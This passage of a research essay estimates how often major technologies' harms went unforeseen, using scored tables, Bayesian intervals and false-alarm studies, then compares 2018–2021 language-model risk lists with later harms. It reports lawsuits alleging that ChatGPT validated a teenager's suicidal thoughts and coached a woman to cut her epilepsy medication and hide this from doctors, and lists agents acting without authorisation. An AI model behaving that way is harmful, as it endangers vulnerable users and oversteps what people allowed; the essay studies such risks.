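| Exhaust, including lead | No | No | No | ? | ? | ? |
| Car-dependent land use | No | No | No | Yes | ? | No |
| Ozone loss from CFCs | No | No | No | No | No | No |
| Greenhouse effect of CFCs | No | No | No | No | No | No |
| Computer crime | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Loss of privacy | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Harm to adolescents' mental health (half weight) | ? | ? | No | Yes | ? | No |
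| Incitement and disinformation (half weight) | ? | ? | No | ? | ? | No |

### The miss rate on each test

A strict scorer counts every "?" as a miss, and a generous scorer counts it as a pass. The two social media harms each have half weight, so the thirteen harms have a total weight of 12. For example, under strict scoring, five full-weight harms and one half-weight harm fail the naming test at mass adoption, which gives a miss rate of 5.5 / 12, or 46%.

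| Test | Introduction, strict | Introduction, generous | Mass adoption, strict | Mass adoption, generous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Named | 67% | 58% | 46% | 17% |
| Explained | 67% | 58% | 67% | 17% |
| Ranked | 83% | 67% | 67% | 58% |

At introduction, most of the harms fail every test, however one scores them. By mass adoption, somebody had named at least half of them, but the ranking figures improve much less. So in most cases where a harm fails at that date, somebody had arguably written it down, but the institutions that set priorities had not taken it up. We can conclude little from the explanation figures for mass adoption, because seven of the thirteen scores are arguable.

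Beck's view implied that older technologies should do worse on naming than newer ones, and at introduction they did. Five of the seven harms of electricity, fossil fuels and cars are not named in any known document from the time, while on generous scoring somebody had named all four harms of the internet and social media. This comparison favors the internet, because researchers had been running computer networks for over twenty years before its 1995 starting date. The scores at mass adoption fit Fressoz better. By then, somebody had at least arguably named all seven of the older harms, but at least four still fail on ranking.

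### How uncertain the rate is

With so few harms, the raw percentages could be far from the true rate. A simple way to allow for this is to start by treating every miss rate between 0 and 1 as equally likely (a uniform prior) and then update on the scores with Bayes' theorem. After *k* misses among *n* harms, the result is a beta distribution with parameters k + 1 and n − k + 1, and its mean is

(k + 1) / (n + 2)

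Five misses among 13 harms would give an estimated rate of 6/15, or 0.40. On these assumptions, the true rate would have a 95% probability of being between about 0.18 and 0.65.

A half-weight harm can enter the formula as half an observation, though this is a rough shortcut. For naming at mass adoption, the strict scores (5.5 misses out of 12) give a mean of 0.46, with an interval of 0.22 to 0.72. The generous scores (2 out of 12) give 0.21, with an interval of 0.05 to 0.45. Counting each arguable score as half a miss gives 0.34, which is a reasonable central figure if one is needed. The same method gives 0.61 for naming at introduction.

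These intervals are too narrow, because they treat the harms as independent and the thirteen harms come from only six technologies. The CFC harms both fail, for related reasons, and the internet harms both pass, partly because Ware's concern about shared computers covered both theft and privacy. Survey statisticians correct for such clusters by calculating an effective number of observations:

n_eff = n / (1 + (b − 1)ρ)

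Here *b* is the average number of harms per technology and *ρ* is the correlation between harms of the same technology. With a total weight of 12 and six technologies, *b* is 2. If *ρ* is 0, there are 12 effective observations. If *ρ* is 0.5, there are 8, and the strict interval widens to about 0.19 to 0.76. If *ρ* is 1, meaning that each technology's harms were either all foreseen or all unforeseen, there are 6, and the interval is about 0.16 to 0.79. Six technologies are too few to estimate *ρ*, so 0.5 seems a sensible default.

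None of these intervals allows for selection bias, which probably pushes the rate up.

### Dropping one case

The next table shows how the miss rate for naming at mass adoption changes when one technology is left out.

| Technology left out | Strict | Generous |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46% | 17% |
| Electricity | 50% | 22% |
| Fossil fuels | 41% | 18% |
| Automobile | 50% | 22% |
| CFCs | 35% | 0% |
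| Internet | 55% | 20% |
| Social media | 45% | 18% |

The generous rate depends entirely on CFCs. Without them, a generous scorer would conclude that somebody had named every dominant harm by the time the technology was in wide use. This is a serious weakness because the choice of CFCs as a case was biased. The strict rate depends less on any single case. At introduction, the rate stays between 50% and 80% under either scoring method, even if any one technology is dropped.

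The nine harms from technologies on Lipsey, Carlaw and Bekar's list provide another check. At introduction, 5 of the 9 fail on naming (56%). At mass adoption, a strict scorer finds 3 misses (33%) and a generous scorer finds none. For the generous score, the formula gives a mean of 9% and an upper limit of about 31%, because nine harms are too few to show that the true rate is zero.

Other choices affect the rate less. Giving the social media harms full weight or no weight moves the strict rate by less than one percentage point. Lead would pass if it had its own row, and adding that row lowers the rate from 46% to 42%.

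### At least one missed harm

People can easily confuse the miss rate with the chance that a technology has at least one missed dominant harm. If the miss rate is *m* and a technology has *h* independent harms, that chance is

1 − (1 − m)^h

If each harm has a 0.4 chance of being missed, independently of the others, the chance of at least one miss for a technology with two harms is 1 − 0.6², or 0.64. With three harms it is 0.78. Most major technologies would therefore have surprised people badly, even though people had foreseen most of the harms. The chance is lower if misses cluster in the same technologies. If two harms were always either both foreseen or both missed, the chance of at least one miss would be 0.4, the same as for a single harm.

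Under strict scoring of whether harms had been named at mass adoption, five of the six technologies, all but the internet, have at least one miss. Under generous scoring, only CFCs have any.

### Larger sets of forecasts

Thirteen harms make a small sample. Studies that scored many more predictions don't solve this problem, because they measure forecast accuracy, the share of predictions that came true, rather than the miss rate, the share of actual harms that nobody predicted. If forecasters predict 100 harms and 45 of them happen, their accuracy is 45% however many other harms occur. If five others occur, the miss rate is 5 of 50, or 10%. If 55 others occur, it is 55 of 100, or 55%.

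*The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940* (Wise, 1976) is the study closest to this question. Wise compared Americans' predictions of new technologies, and of their effects, with what later happened. Fewer than half of the predictions had come true or were on the way to doing so. Predictions of effects were significantly less accurate than predictions of technical change, which supports the idea that consequences are harder to foresee. *Futurism's Track Record*, an informal post about old predictions, reports the same impression of futurists' predictions of long-term social consequences.

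Wise also found that accuracy was at best weakly related to general technical expertise and unrelated to expertise in the subject of the prediction. This is some reason to doubt that specialists would write much better risk lists. But the effects he studied include benefits as well as harms, and his data omit any harm that nobody predicted.

Albright examined a hundred innovations that the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed as "very likely" in their 1967 book *The Year 2000*. Eight experts separately rated each forecast from 1 ("Bingo") to 5 ("What were they thinking?"), and a forecast counted as accurate if its average was 2 or lower (Muehlhauser 2016, *Evaluation of some technology forecasts from "The Year 2000"*). About 45% of the forecasts met that standard. The best-rated forecasts included business use of computers and direct satellite broadcasting, while the worst-rated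 included human hibernation and the use of nuclear explosives for digging.

Kahn and Wiener wrote that they would probably agree with 90–95% of such forecasts. Muehlhauser concludes that they probably meant the forecasts as predictions rather than something weaker. They followed the hundred forecasts with 25 "less likely" possibilities, to which they gave odds of between one to five and five to one. The most likely of those would have a probability of about 83%, so they must have thought the hundred were even more likely, and on that reading they were very overconfident.

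Albright's finding of overconfidence is a reason to distrust the probabilities given for the scenarios in a risk table, but it doesn't show how many scenarios Kahn and Wiener left out. Their hundred items were also inventions, so a harm could hardly have appeared among them. Albright wondered whether steady trends such as Moore's law, the regular increase in the number of components on a chip, had made computing easier to predict than other fields. Those trends would help much less in predicting what people would do with computers.

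Mullins (2018), in *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts*, used a much larger set of 423 forecasts from 16 documents, covering population, energy, the environment and other subjects as well as technology. All the forecasts were for at least ten years ahead. A forecast counted as successful if its timing was off by no more than 30% of the forecast period, so an event predicted in 1990 for 2000 had to occur between 1997 and 2003. Every forecasting method did better than uninformed guessing, and trend analysis did better than expert opinion.

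That last result is encouraging for harms that grow steadily from something people already measure, such as warming from carbon dioxide. But even an accurate projection of CFC production would not have revealed the effect on ozone. The funder also chose Mullins's documents partly for their analytical rigour, so they were not a random sample, and her team could verify only 435 of the 761 forecasts that were specific enough to check. Open Philanthropy's *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* concludes that it is hard to learn much from past forecasting exercises, partly because so many forecasts are too vague to judge.

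### Alleged false alarms

A low miss rate means little if people also feared many harms that never happened. Steffen Foss Hansen and his colleagues looked for such false alarms in government regulation. In 2001, when the European Environment Agency was preparing the first volume of *Late lessons*, its editors had asked industry representatives for examples of precautions that turned out to be unnecessary, but received no suitable ones.

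Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner (2007), in *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health*, searched the literature, interviewed experts and found 88 cases that somebody had described as false alarms. They accepted a case only if a regulator had acted against a suspected risk and later evidence showed with "high confidence", meaning at least 67%, that the risk did not exist. They relied on international scientific reviews where possible, then on national ones, then on journal articles.

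Only four cases passed. A later chapter by Hansen and Tickner, *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, lists the verdict on every case. The totals are below.

| Verdict | Cases |
|---|---|
| Evidence still unsettled ("the jury is still out") | 32 |
| Real risk | 28 |
| Alarm that led to no regulation | 11 |
| Critics considered only part of the risk | 7 |
| Precaution that created another risk | 6 |
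| Genuine false alarm | 4 |

One of the four was the American swine flu campaign of 1976. Twelve soldiers at a base in New Jersey fell ill with a virus like the one that caused the 1918 pandemic, and one died. According to several theories about flu cycles, a major epidemic was due. The government set out to vaccinate the whole population and reached 40 million people before it stopped, after reports that the vaccine might cause a rare nerve disease, and the epidemic never came. The other three were the refusal to approve food irradiation, extra planting against a maize disease, and a warning label on the sweetener saccharin, which causes bladder cancer in rats by a mechanism that seems not to apply to humans.

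Hansen and Tickner conclude that fear of false alarms is a poor reason to avoid precautions. The critics badly misjudged some of the 88 cases on their list. Ozone loss and global warming, two of the thirteen harms scored above, are included because writers in the 1990s had dismissed them as false alarms.

Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, objected that an uncertain or even non-existent risk could count as "real" under the team's criteria. He said they had treated deliberately pessimistic regulatory assumptions as true values, and statistical associations as proof of cause. In one case they had assumed that children swallowed contaminated soil, then used that assumption as evidence that the feared danger from dioxin, a toxic pollutant, was real. He thought this might explain why they found so few false alarms.

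Hansen and Tickner admit that the categories are partly subjective and that other researchers might sort some cases differently. But they published the full list so that anyone can repeat the exercise, and they argue that with so many cases the main conclusion should hold. They also suggest that false alarms should be rare because regulators act slowly, affected companies challenge them, and the usual standards of scientific proof make it easier to miss a real danger than to report a false one.

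Cox seems right about the criteria. Hansen's team set a standard for proving harmlessness that is very hard to meet, and they note in their chapter that the International Agency for Research on Cancer had put only one substance in its category "probably not carcinogenic to humans". A false alarm can therefore stay "unsettled" almost indefinitely. If we count only the confirmed false alarms and the real risks, 4 of 32 were false alarms, or about 13%. If all the unsettled cases proved harmless, the figure would be 36 of 64, or 56%. Even so, the critics who supplied the cases had good reason to choose their best examples, and at least some of those were clearly real dangers.

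Neither figure is a false-alarm rate for public warnings in general, because Hansen's team excluded alarms that governments ignored, such as the claim that the measles-mumps-rubella vaccine causes autism.

A more neutrally chosen set of warnings gives a higher share of false ones than their verdicts do. Allan Mazur of Syracuse University took 31 public controversies about health and technology between 1948 and 1971 from an earlier researcher's list and judged them with decades of hindsight. According to Resources' *True Warnings and False Alarms*, a review of his book, 18 of the warnings were valid and 13 (42%) were false. Warnings from ordinary research at a recognised scientific institution were more often valid than those from a government agent or campaign group, while the amount of publicity was unrelated to whether a warning was valid.

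Mazur's judgements aren't final either. Hansen's team took some of the 88 cases from his book and classed some of those as real risks, including the scare over the flavouring monosodium glutamate.

### Why the miss rate needs a false-alarm rate

A longer list of predicted dangers can have a lower miss rate and still be less useful. Suppose a technology will cause ten dominant harms. One group lists 12 dangers, including six of those harms, so its miss rate is 40%. Another lists 200, including nine of them, so its miss rate is 10%. If there is only enough money to investigate 12 dangers, and no way to tell in advance which are real, investigators using the short list would cover six of the harms, while those picking 12 dangers at random from the long list would cover about 0.5 on average.

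Mazur points out that false alarms do harm too, because they waste money, frighten people needlessly and damage regulators' credibility, which makes the next real danger harder to deal with.

A false-alarm rate would also show how seriously to take a harm because it is on a list. By Bayes' theorem, listing multiplies the odds that a harm is real by

(1 − m) / f

where *m* is the miss rate and *f* is the share of harmless possibilities that people also listed. With a miss rate of 0.4, an *f* of 0.1 would multiply the odds by six. If *f* were 0.6, being on the list would mean nothing. Historians can't measure *f* directly, because nobody can count the harms that never happened and that nobody feared. Mazur's 42% is a different quantity, the share of public warnings that proved false, though it does at least show that false alarms were common.

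The six case histories mention several false alarms, including fears of electrified front-door keys and of coal smoke heating the Earth almost to boiling point. Historians chose these examples because they were interesting, so counting them would not give a rate. A proper count would require going through a fixed set of newspapers, inquiries and textbooks for each technology and recording every danger mentioned.

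Until somebody does that, the ranking test offers some protection. A writer can name any number of dangers, but officials, insurers and textbook authors can treat only a few as the main ones, so a harm is much less likely to pass this test by luck. But using the test also raises the miss rate at mass adoption from 58% to 67%.

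## Why diffuse harms are missed more often than accidents

An acute harm, such as a shock or a crash, follows its cause quickly and visibly. A diffuse harm builds up slowly over many people or places, so no single event reveals it. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article, argues that the harms of innovation tend to be "unanticipated, diffuse, delayed, and collective". It relies on examples and doesn't count them, but the thirteen scored harms allow a rough count.

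### The comparison

Four of the harms are acute: electric shock and fire, car crashes, computer crime, and dependence on the electricity supply, which is included because blackouts are sudden. The other nine are diffuse, although incitement can also end in sudden violence. The two social media harms count as half each, so the acute group has a total weight of 4 and the diffuse group 8. The table gives the miss rates.

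| Test | Acute, strict | Acute, generous | Diffuse, strict | Diffuse, generous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Named at introduction | 25% | 25% | 88% | 75% |
| Named at mass adoption | 25% | 0% | 56% | 25% |
| Ranked at mass adoption | 25% | 25% | 88% | 75% |

Diffuse harms do worse than acute ones in every row, but the sample is very small. Under strict scoring, and ignoring the half weights, 1 of the 4 acute harms and 8 of the 9 diffuse harms had not been named at introduction. If the labels "acute" and "diffuse" were assigned at random, the acute group would do at least this well about 5% of the time. For naming at mass adoption, the same probability is about 34%.

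Even the 5% is unreliable, because harms of the same technology are not independent and whoever sorts the harms already knows the scores. Dependence on electricity grows over decades, so it could reasonably count as diffuse, and counting it that way would cut the 5% to about 1%. The comparison is therefore only suggestive, and the case for a general pattern depends more on whether there are good reasons to expect one.

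### Harms that appear only at scale

A trial can miss a harm simply because it is rare. Suppose a product injures one user in 100,000 each year. A year-long trial with 1,000 users has a 99% chance of finding no injuries, but a billion users would suffer 10,000 injuries a year.

Some harms do not exist on a small scale. Suppose each user of a technology releases a kilogram of some gas a year, and natural processes can remove 100,000 tonnes a year. The gas would accumulate only with more than 100 million users, so no smaller trial would show any accumulation, however carefully the researchers measured. With a billion users, nine tenths of the million tonnes released each year would accumulate. Smog is a real example, because it takes a city full of cars to produce it.

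Drug companies test a new drug on animals, then on a few volunteers, then on many more, and follow the results after it goes on sale. Andrews contrasts this with social media companies, which run local trials only to check that a product works technically before releasing it at scale.

### Delay

If a harm takes twenty years to appear and the number of users doubles every two years, a technology will have about a thousand times its original number of users when the first injuries appear. By then the injured people will also have changed jobs, moved house and used many other products, so the cause will be hard to identify.

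A delayed harm is worse if it continues after people stop the activity that causes it. Klinke and Renn treat delay, how long the damage lasts, and whether it can be reversed as separate criteria for evaluating risks. CFCs rate badly on all three, because the gas already in the air keeps destroying ozone for decades after production ends.

### A small rise in a common illness

Suppose 10% of people normally get some illness in a given year, and a new product raises this to 10.5% among its users. If 50 million people use it, 250,000 more of them will get ill that year. A doctor with 2,000 patients, all of them users, would see about 210 cases instead of 200, and chance alone typically moves that count by about 13.

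The number of people a study needs in each group, users and non-users, is roughly

n ≈ 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the rates of illness in the two groups. The 7.85 gives the study an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. For rates of 10% and 10.5%, *n* is about 58,000. A study with 1,000 people in each group would miss the rise more than nine times in ten. Grandjean, in *Science for precautionary decision‑making*, warns that people often call such a result "negative" and take it as evidence of safety. The committee that cleared leaded petrol in 1926 had examined 252 workers.

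Rare illnesses are much easier to notice than a rise in deaths that are already common. The European Environment Agency's *More or less precaution?* describes three chemicals for which four to seven cases were enough to bring prompt regulation. Two of them caused very rare cancers, and the third damaged men's sperm. By contrast, Henneman and colleagues used millions of death records to study coal particles, which raise a death rate that is already high among older people.

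### Changes in how people live

Testing a machine does not show how people will rearrange their lives around it. Car-dependent land use is the best example among the scored harms, because the distances people had to travel grew only after enough families, shops and employers had moved.

When people adjust to a new technology, they can partly cancel its benefit or even reverse it. People drive more when cars use less fuel per mile, and *Social Control of Technological Risks* estimates that this cancels up to a third of the fuel savings. Andrews cites a hospital computer system for ordering treatment that was meant to reduce medical errors, but patient deaths rose significantly after it was introduced.

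This explanation does not apply to every diffuse harm. The damage CFCs do to ozone depends on chemistry and the amount released, and hardly at all on how people use refrigerators.

### Nobody looking, or nobody telling

When a harm costs each of ten million people ten dollars, none of them has a reason to pay for a study. Companies also have little reason to pay for one if most of the harm falls on others. In the 1980s, the US National Research Council found that 78% of the most commonly produced industrial chemicals lacked even minimal toxicity data.

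Academic researchers do not reliably study the chemicals that most need it. Grandjean searched 78 environmental and toxicology journals for 2000 to 2009 and found 8,926 links to lead, which doctors had long known was poisonous. Thirteen widely produced chemicals that American regulators considered in special need of study had 352 links in total, and five of them had none. The regulators published their list only in 2006, but coverage was much the same in 2010 and 2011. Grandjean blames career pressures and the available equipment. A laboratory can measure a familiar metal and have enough for a paper within a week or so, but an unfamiliar chemical may require costly new methods and leave a young scientist with nothing to publish for a long time.

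Public funders also spent more on developing products than on studying hazards. The European Environment Agency reports that only about 3% of €28.5 billion in European Union research funding for nanotechnology, biotechnology and information technology went to research on their possible dangers.

*Unrecognized, concealed or forgotten* (Lyytimäki, Assmuth and Hildén, 2011) points out that existing knowledge about a risk can fail to reach the people discussing it. Molina and Rowland used existing reaction rates whose relevance to CFCs nobody had recognised. The asbestos industry concealed mouse studies that could have reduced its sales.

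### Merton and Collingridge

The sociologist Robert K. Merton gave a general account in a 1936 essay, *The Unanticipated Consequences of Purposive Social Action*. He named five causes:

- Ignorance: people don't know enough to predict the result.
- Error: they reason badly, for example by assuming that what worked before will work again.
- Immediate interest: they want the intended result so much that they don't consider others.
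- Basic values: they feel bound to act whatever follows.
- Self-defeating prediction: a public forecast changes behaviour, so that the forecast fails.

*Technology and Control under (Moral) Uncertainty* quotes David Collingridge's argument in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) that people can control a technology while it is new, but know too little about its harms at that stage to justify doing so. By the time the harms are apparent, control has become expensive and slow.

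| Explanation | Merton | Collingridge |
|---|---|---|
| Appears only at scale | Ignorance | Yes |
| Delay | Ignorance | Yes |
| Small rise in a common illness | Ignorance, or error if people read a weak study as proof of safety | Partly, because the harm may stay hidden even when use is wide |
| Changes in how people live | Ignorance; self-defeating prediction only if people are reacting to a forecast | Yes |
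| Nobody looking | Immediate interest | No |
| Silence | No, because somebody did anticipate the harm | Partly, because people who profit from a technology resist control |

Collingridge's dilemma explains why harms in general come to light late, but not why acute harms are foreseen more often than diffuse ones. People had named three of the four acute harms by the time the relevant technology was introduced. *Social Control of Technological Risks* suggests that this is because new technologies often do damage in familiar ways. In 1882, for example, people didn't need experience of power stations to know what a fire does. According to the article, a newly discovered mechanism of harm should predict trouble better than a new technology does.

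A serious alternative to the explanations above is that diffuse harms may be missed because they arise in unfamiliar ways. All four acute harms work in fairly familiar ways, while smog and ozone loss depended on chemistry that nobody had worked out. Loss of privacy is diffuse, but people foresaw it because they already understood what a file on someone could do. Thirteen harms are too few to separate the effects of diffuseness and unfamiliarity.

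### Unseen or discounted

Another objection is that people saw many diffuse harms but underrated them. On generous scoring, someone had named three quarters of the diffuse harms, by weight, before mass adoption, but only a quarter pass on ranking. CFCs account for all the harms that this scoring counts as unnamed at that date. Excluding them, two thirds of the diffuse harms, by weight, still fail on ranking. Grandjean quotes the European Environment Agency's view that a lack of political will seemed to matter even more in its case histories than a lack of trusted information.

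There are good reasons to expect the public to worry less about diffuse harms than about accidents. Kasperson et al. (1988) note that the public's response to a risk depends partly on how familiar it is and whether it could cause a catastrophe. Coal smoke is familiar and kills people one at a time. *Social Control of Technological Risks* compares an estimated 13,200 American deaths from coal power in 2010 with about 4,000 projected deaths from the Chernobyl nuclear accident of 1986. On those figures, coal power killed more Americans in one year than three accidents like Chernobyl would have, yet nuclear power has much stricter safeguards.

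Boin, Ekengren and Rhinard (2020), in *Hiding in Plain Sight*, call a slowly growing threat of this kind a "creeping crisis", and they treat the threat's growth and the attention it gets as separate variables. Attention can fall while the threat grows, especially if officials successfully treat a symptom. For example, people in a city that had cut its soot emissions might well have lost interest in smoke while the chimneys kept emitting sulphur dioxide.

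*Social Control of Technological Risks* also has evidence on the other side, that smog, ozone loss, acid rain and the build-up of pesticides in wildlife all became political issues quickly once scientists had explained them. This suggests that ignorance had been the obstacle. The article treats warming as an exception because its basic mechanism had been known for more than a century. But these are all famous issues, and the list would probably leave out a harm that scientists explained and everyone then ignored. Controls to prevent asbestosis, for example, came decades after Lucy Deane's report.

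Each reading probably fits a different period. When the technologies were introduced, people had named at most a quarter of the diffuse harms, so officials had few warnings to rank. By the time of mass adoption, most of the warnings existed, and the larger failure was in how officials ranked them.

Calculating a false-alarm rate requires a count of recorded dangers. That count would also be a better test of why diffuse harms are missed, if it covered a random sample of technologies and people who did not know the outcomes labelled each danger acute or diffuse. If people mainly fail to see diffuse harms, these should be missing from the early documents more often than acute ones. If people see them but give them lower priority, they should appear about as often, but action should take longer to follow once they have been explained, even when contemporaries thought them as large and well proven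 as acute harms. This comparison would be hard to make for AI from incident reports alone, because they tend to under-record slow, systemic harms.

### Questions for finding diffuse harms

These mechanisms suggest questions to ask about a new technology. One is which people were missing from the tests. That question comes from Grandjean's list of assumptions that turned out to be wrong, such as the belief that a substance harmless to adult male workers is harmless to everyone.

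1. If a billion people used this, what would build up, and where would it go?
2. What could its by-products turn into after they leave the source?
3. How long might an injury take to appear, and how many people will be using the technology by then?
4. If everyone stopped using it, would the damage stop?
5. Which common illness or social problem could it make slightly worse, and who has enough records to tell?
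6. Who will come into contact with it but is missing from the tests?
7. What will people stop doing, building or maintaining once they have it?
8. Whose job is it to look for harm, and can they publish without the seller's permission?
9. Could fixing the most visible problem leave a less visible one in place?

Most of the fears these questions raise will prove unfounded, so each one needs a measurement that would show early on whether it is justified. Asking in 1930 where CFCs would go would have given scientists a reason to start measuring them as soon as Lovelock had built his detector, about ten years before he found them over Ireland, although the question alone would not have revealed the danger to ozone.

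## Language models: predicted misuse and observed harm

A language model learns from a huge amount of text to predict which words come next, so it can write essays, emails or computer code on request. The early fears about language models are recorded in long public reports, several by the companies that built the models, whereas anyone studying early fears about electricity or the automobile has to search old newspapers.

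Language models have no obvious date of introduction. OpenAI let selected developers use its GPT-3 model from June 2020 and had dropped the waiting list by March 2022. This section uses the end of 2021 as the cut-off, when few members of the public had used such a system. Nobody can yet say which harms will dominate, so the scores below serve as a check on the historical rate and are not included in it.

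### The lists of 2018 to 2021

In February 2017, experts on AI, computer security, drones and terrorism met in Oxford to discuss how people might deliberately use AI to do harm. A year later, *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin et al., 2018) sorted the threats into digital, physical and political ones. The digital threats included fraud and the imitation of people's voices. A criminal could send a crude message to many people or a convincing one to a few, and software that wrote convincing messages would make it easier to send them to many. The physical threats included swarms of small drones, and the political ones included surveillance, propaganda and manipulated videos.

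Brundage and colleagues considered only deliberate harm, and only technology that existed or seemed plausible within five years. They left out mass unemployment and races between companies that neglect safety, though they called such threats "real, important, and urgent". They left accidents to a separate field, AI safety, which tries to make systems do what their designers and users intend. These were known omissions, in the terms that Drouin and colleagues use for nuclear plants.

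OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February 2019 but at first published only the smallest of its four versions, because it feared that people would use the larger ones to write fake news, impersonate others in email or automate abuse on social media. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) describes how the company then monitored online forums known for disinformation and hate campaigns. People there discussed misusing GPT-2, mostly while the press was covering it, but few seemed able to do it. OpenAI released the largest version nine months after announcing the model. Solaiman and colleagues cautioned that governments and sophisticated criminals are hard to observe, and that an easy-to-use tool could one day let unskilled people misuse such models.

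By the launch of GPT-3 in 2020, OpenAI's researchers also expected fraudulent academic essays and the abuse of legal and government processes. They had measured gender bias too, and found that for 83% of 388 occupations, GPT-3 was more likely to continue a sentence about the occupation with a word for a man than a word for a woman.

The most systematic of the early lists came from DeepMind, an AI laboratory owned by Google. Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues (2021), in *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models*, described 21 risks in six areas:

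- discrimination and toxic language
- leaks of private or dangerous information
- misinformation
- malicious use
- harms from talking to a system that seems human
- effects on jobs, creative work and the environment

The researchers marked each risk as already observed or only anticipated. They classed misinformation as observed and expected it to persist, because a model learns which sentences are likely, and a likely sentence need not be true. A model trained on text saying that Leila owns a car and Max owns a cat may well write that Leila owns a cat. They also argued that a model that was right 99% of the time might be more dangerous than one right half the time, because people would come to rely on it.

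*On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) covers large models that other people adapt for many purposes. In its section on misuse, Bosselut, Grossman and Newman concentrate on manipulative content and harassment. According to the section on fairness, when a few models underlie many products, a bias in one model can spread to everything built on it.

These lists overlap partly because the same people worked on them. Miles Brundage, for example, led the 2018 report and helped write OpenAI's 2019 report. Agreement between the lists is therefore weaker evidence than it would be if their authors had no connection.

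### What OpenAI prepared for and what it met

OpenAI's *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022), which Brundage also co-wrote, compares the company's expectations with almost two years of experience. OpenAI had designed its rules and misuse detection mainly around dangers that it and other researchers had predicted, such as misleading political content from GPT-3 and malicious software from Codex, its code-writing model. It later stopped hundreds of people or groups from misusing GPT-3 for a much wider range of purposes than political disinformation. Some promoted dubious medical products with spam, and others used the model to role-play racist fantasies.

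OpenAI did not foresee some of this misuse, and it foresaw the rest but did not expect it to be so common. It seems to have foreseen medical spam but ranked it too low, since it had discussed spam in both 2019 and 2020. Racist role-play is harder to classify because the early lists cover toxic language extensively, but much of that material concerns models that produce it when nobody wants it, and here the user was asking for it.

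OpenAI correctly identified disinformation as a risk, but it expected the long misleading articles that earlier propagandists had employed people to write. It therefore limited the length of the text that its models could produce. A pilot study of longer texts then showed that the limits had little effect on how often users broke the rules. The company came to think that short posts might be more dangerous, because they can draw attention to existing misleading material.

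OpenAI's account is limited as evidence because the company gave no breakdown of the cases and could count only the misuse it detected. Competent propagandists might have escaped notice or used a different model, and the company's review of proposed uses may have kept some of them out. Still, a detection system built to find political content and malware should have been best at finding those, so the variety of other misuse is probably not just a result of where the company looked.

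### Six harms against the lists

The next table compares four of the lists with six harms that have since drawn attention. These harms are already well known, so the selection favours harms that appear quickly. "None known" means the same as in the earlier tables. An agent is a model that answers questions and also takes actions, such as running programs or sending messages.

| Harm | Brundage and colleagues, 2018 | Solaiman and colleagues, 2019 | OpenAI on GPT-3, 2020 | Weidinger and colleagues, 2021 |
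|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Sexual images made without consent | Arguable, under manipulated videos | None known | None known | Left out, because the list covers text only |
| Emotional reliance and self-harm | Left out as unintended | None known | None known | Yes |
| False citations | Left out as unintended | None known | None known | Arguable, from an example |
| Cheating in education | None known | None known | Yes | Yes, in one sentence |
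| Unauthorized actions by agents | Left out as unintended | None known | None known | Largely left out as too far ahead |

#### Fraud and sexual images

Fraud is the clearest case of a misuse that was predicted and later observed. Weidinger and colleagues explained that most email scams automate only the first message and a person has to take over after that. They reasoned that a model that could keep the conversation going would find gullible victims more cheaply. *The AI Model Risk Catalog* (Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues, 2025) found that fraud, scams and targeted manipulation made up 15% of the AI incidents in a public database. In one case, criminals used deepfakes (realistic fake videos) to cheat immigrants to Canada out of thousands of dollars.

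Sexual images come from image and video generators, which Weidinger and colleagues excluded, saying that models combining language with pictures needed their own assessment. Someone who consulted only the lists about language models would therefore have missed this harm, although it was already happening and lawyers knew about it. *Video Deepfake Abuse* (2025) cites a 2021 law journal article on how the law was failing victims of deepfake pornography, and *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024) cites news of a 2009 prosecution in Tennessee for "virtual pornography". Such images have since become easier to produce in bulk. According to a headline cited in *Video Deepfake Abuse*, Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models, was hosting 5,000 "nonconsensual" models of real people.

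#### Emotional reliance and self-harm

By the end of 2026, many people had sued over this harm. Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides* describes a 2025 lawsuit against OpenAI by Matt and Maria Raine, whose son Adam had taken his own life at 16. The parents say that ChatGPT, the company's chatbot, validated his most self-destructive thoughts. CBS News' *She confided in ChatGPT the night of her suicide* reports a similar suit by a mother who blames the chatbot's design for her daughter's death. In October 2026, Tech Justice Law, which represents plaintiffs, announced three more suits, one over the death of a 15-year-old.

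Black Enterprise's *OpenAI Sued After ChatGPT Allegedly Coached A User To Stop Seizure Medication* (2026) describes a related case, in which the parents of a 31-year-old woman say that ChatGPT gave her a schedule for reducing her epilepsy medication and encouraged her to hide the change from her doctors. OpenAI replied that the case involved an older version and that newer ones are better at recognising urgent situations. The article also cites a Reuters report that eight American states have sued over harm to users. The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026), a local news story from 1 December, reports 33 coordinated lawsuits against the company.

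These are allegations, and a person who confides in a chatbot while in despair may be in danger whatever it answers. The number of lawsuits also depends on lawyers and publicity, so it does not measure how many people the chatbot has harmed.

Hindustan Times reported that OpenAI attributed the harm in the Raine case partly to "unforeseeable use". Even if no one could have foreseen that particular use, the record shows fairly clearly that people had foreseen the general danger. In 2021 Weidinger and colleagues warned that a model might truthfully answer a question about suicide methods when it should recommend a helpline. They also described a test in which doctors asked a medical chatbot based on GPT-3 whether an imaginary patient should kill themselves, and it said yes. By March 2022 OpenAI had software to detect text about self-harm.

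It is less clear that anyone had explained the harm the Raines describe, in which a chatbot validates someone's thoughts. A helpline number is a sensible response to a single dangerous question, but it may do little for someone who has come to treat the chatbot as a confidant. Weidinger and colleagues foresaw people turning to a human-like system for psychotherapy, and they discussed telling users clearly that they are talking to a machine. But they also cited research in which people responded socially to human-like chatbots even though they knew the chatbots were not human. The precautions of 2021 might therefore have prevented only part of the later harm.

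#### Citations, cheating and agents

A scorer can test the last three harms for foresight without settling how large they have become.

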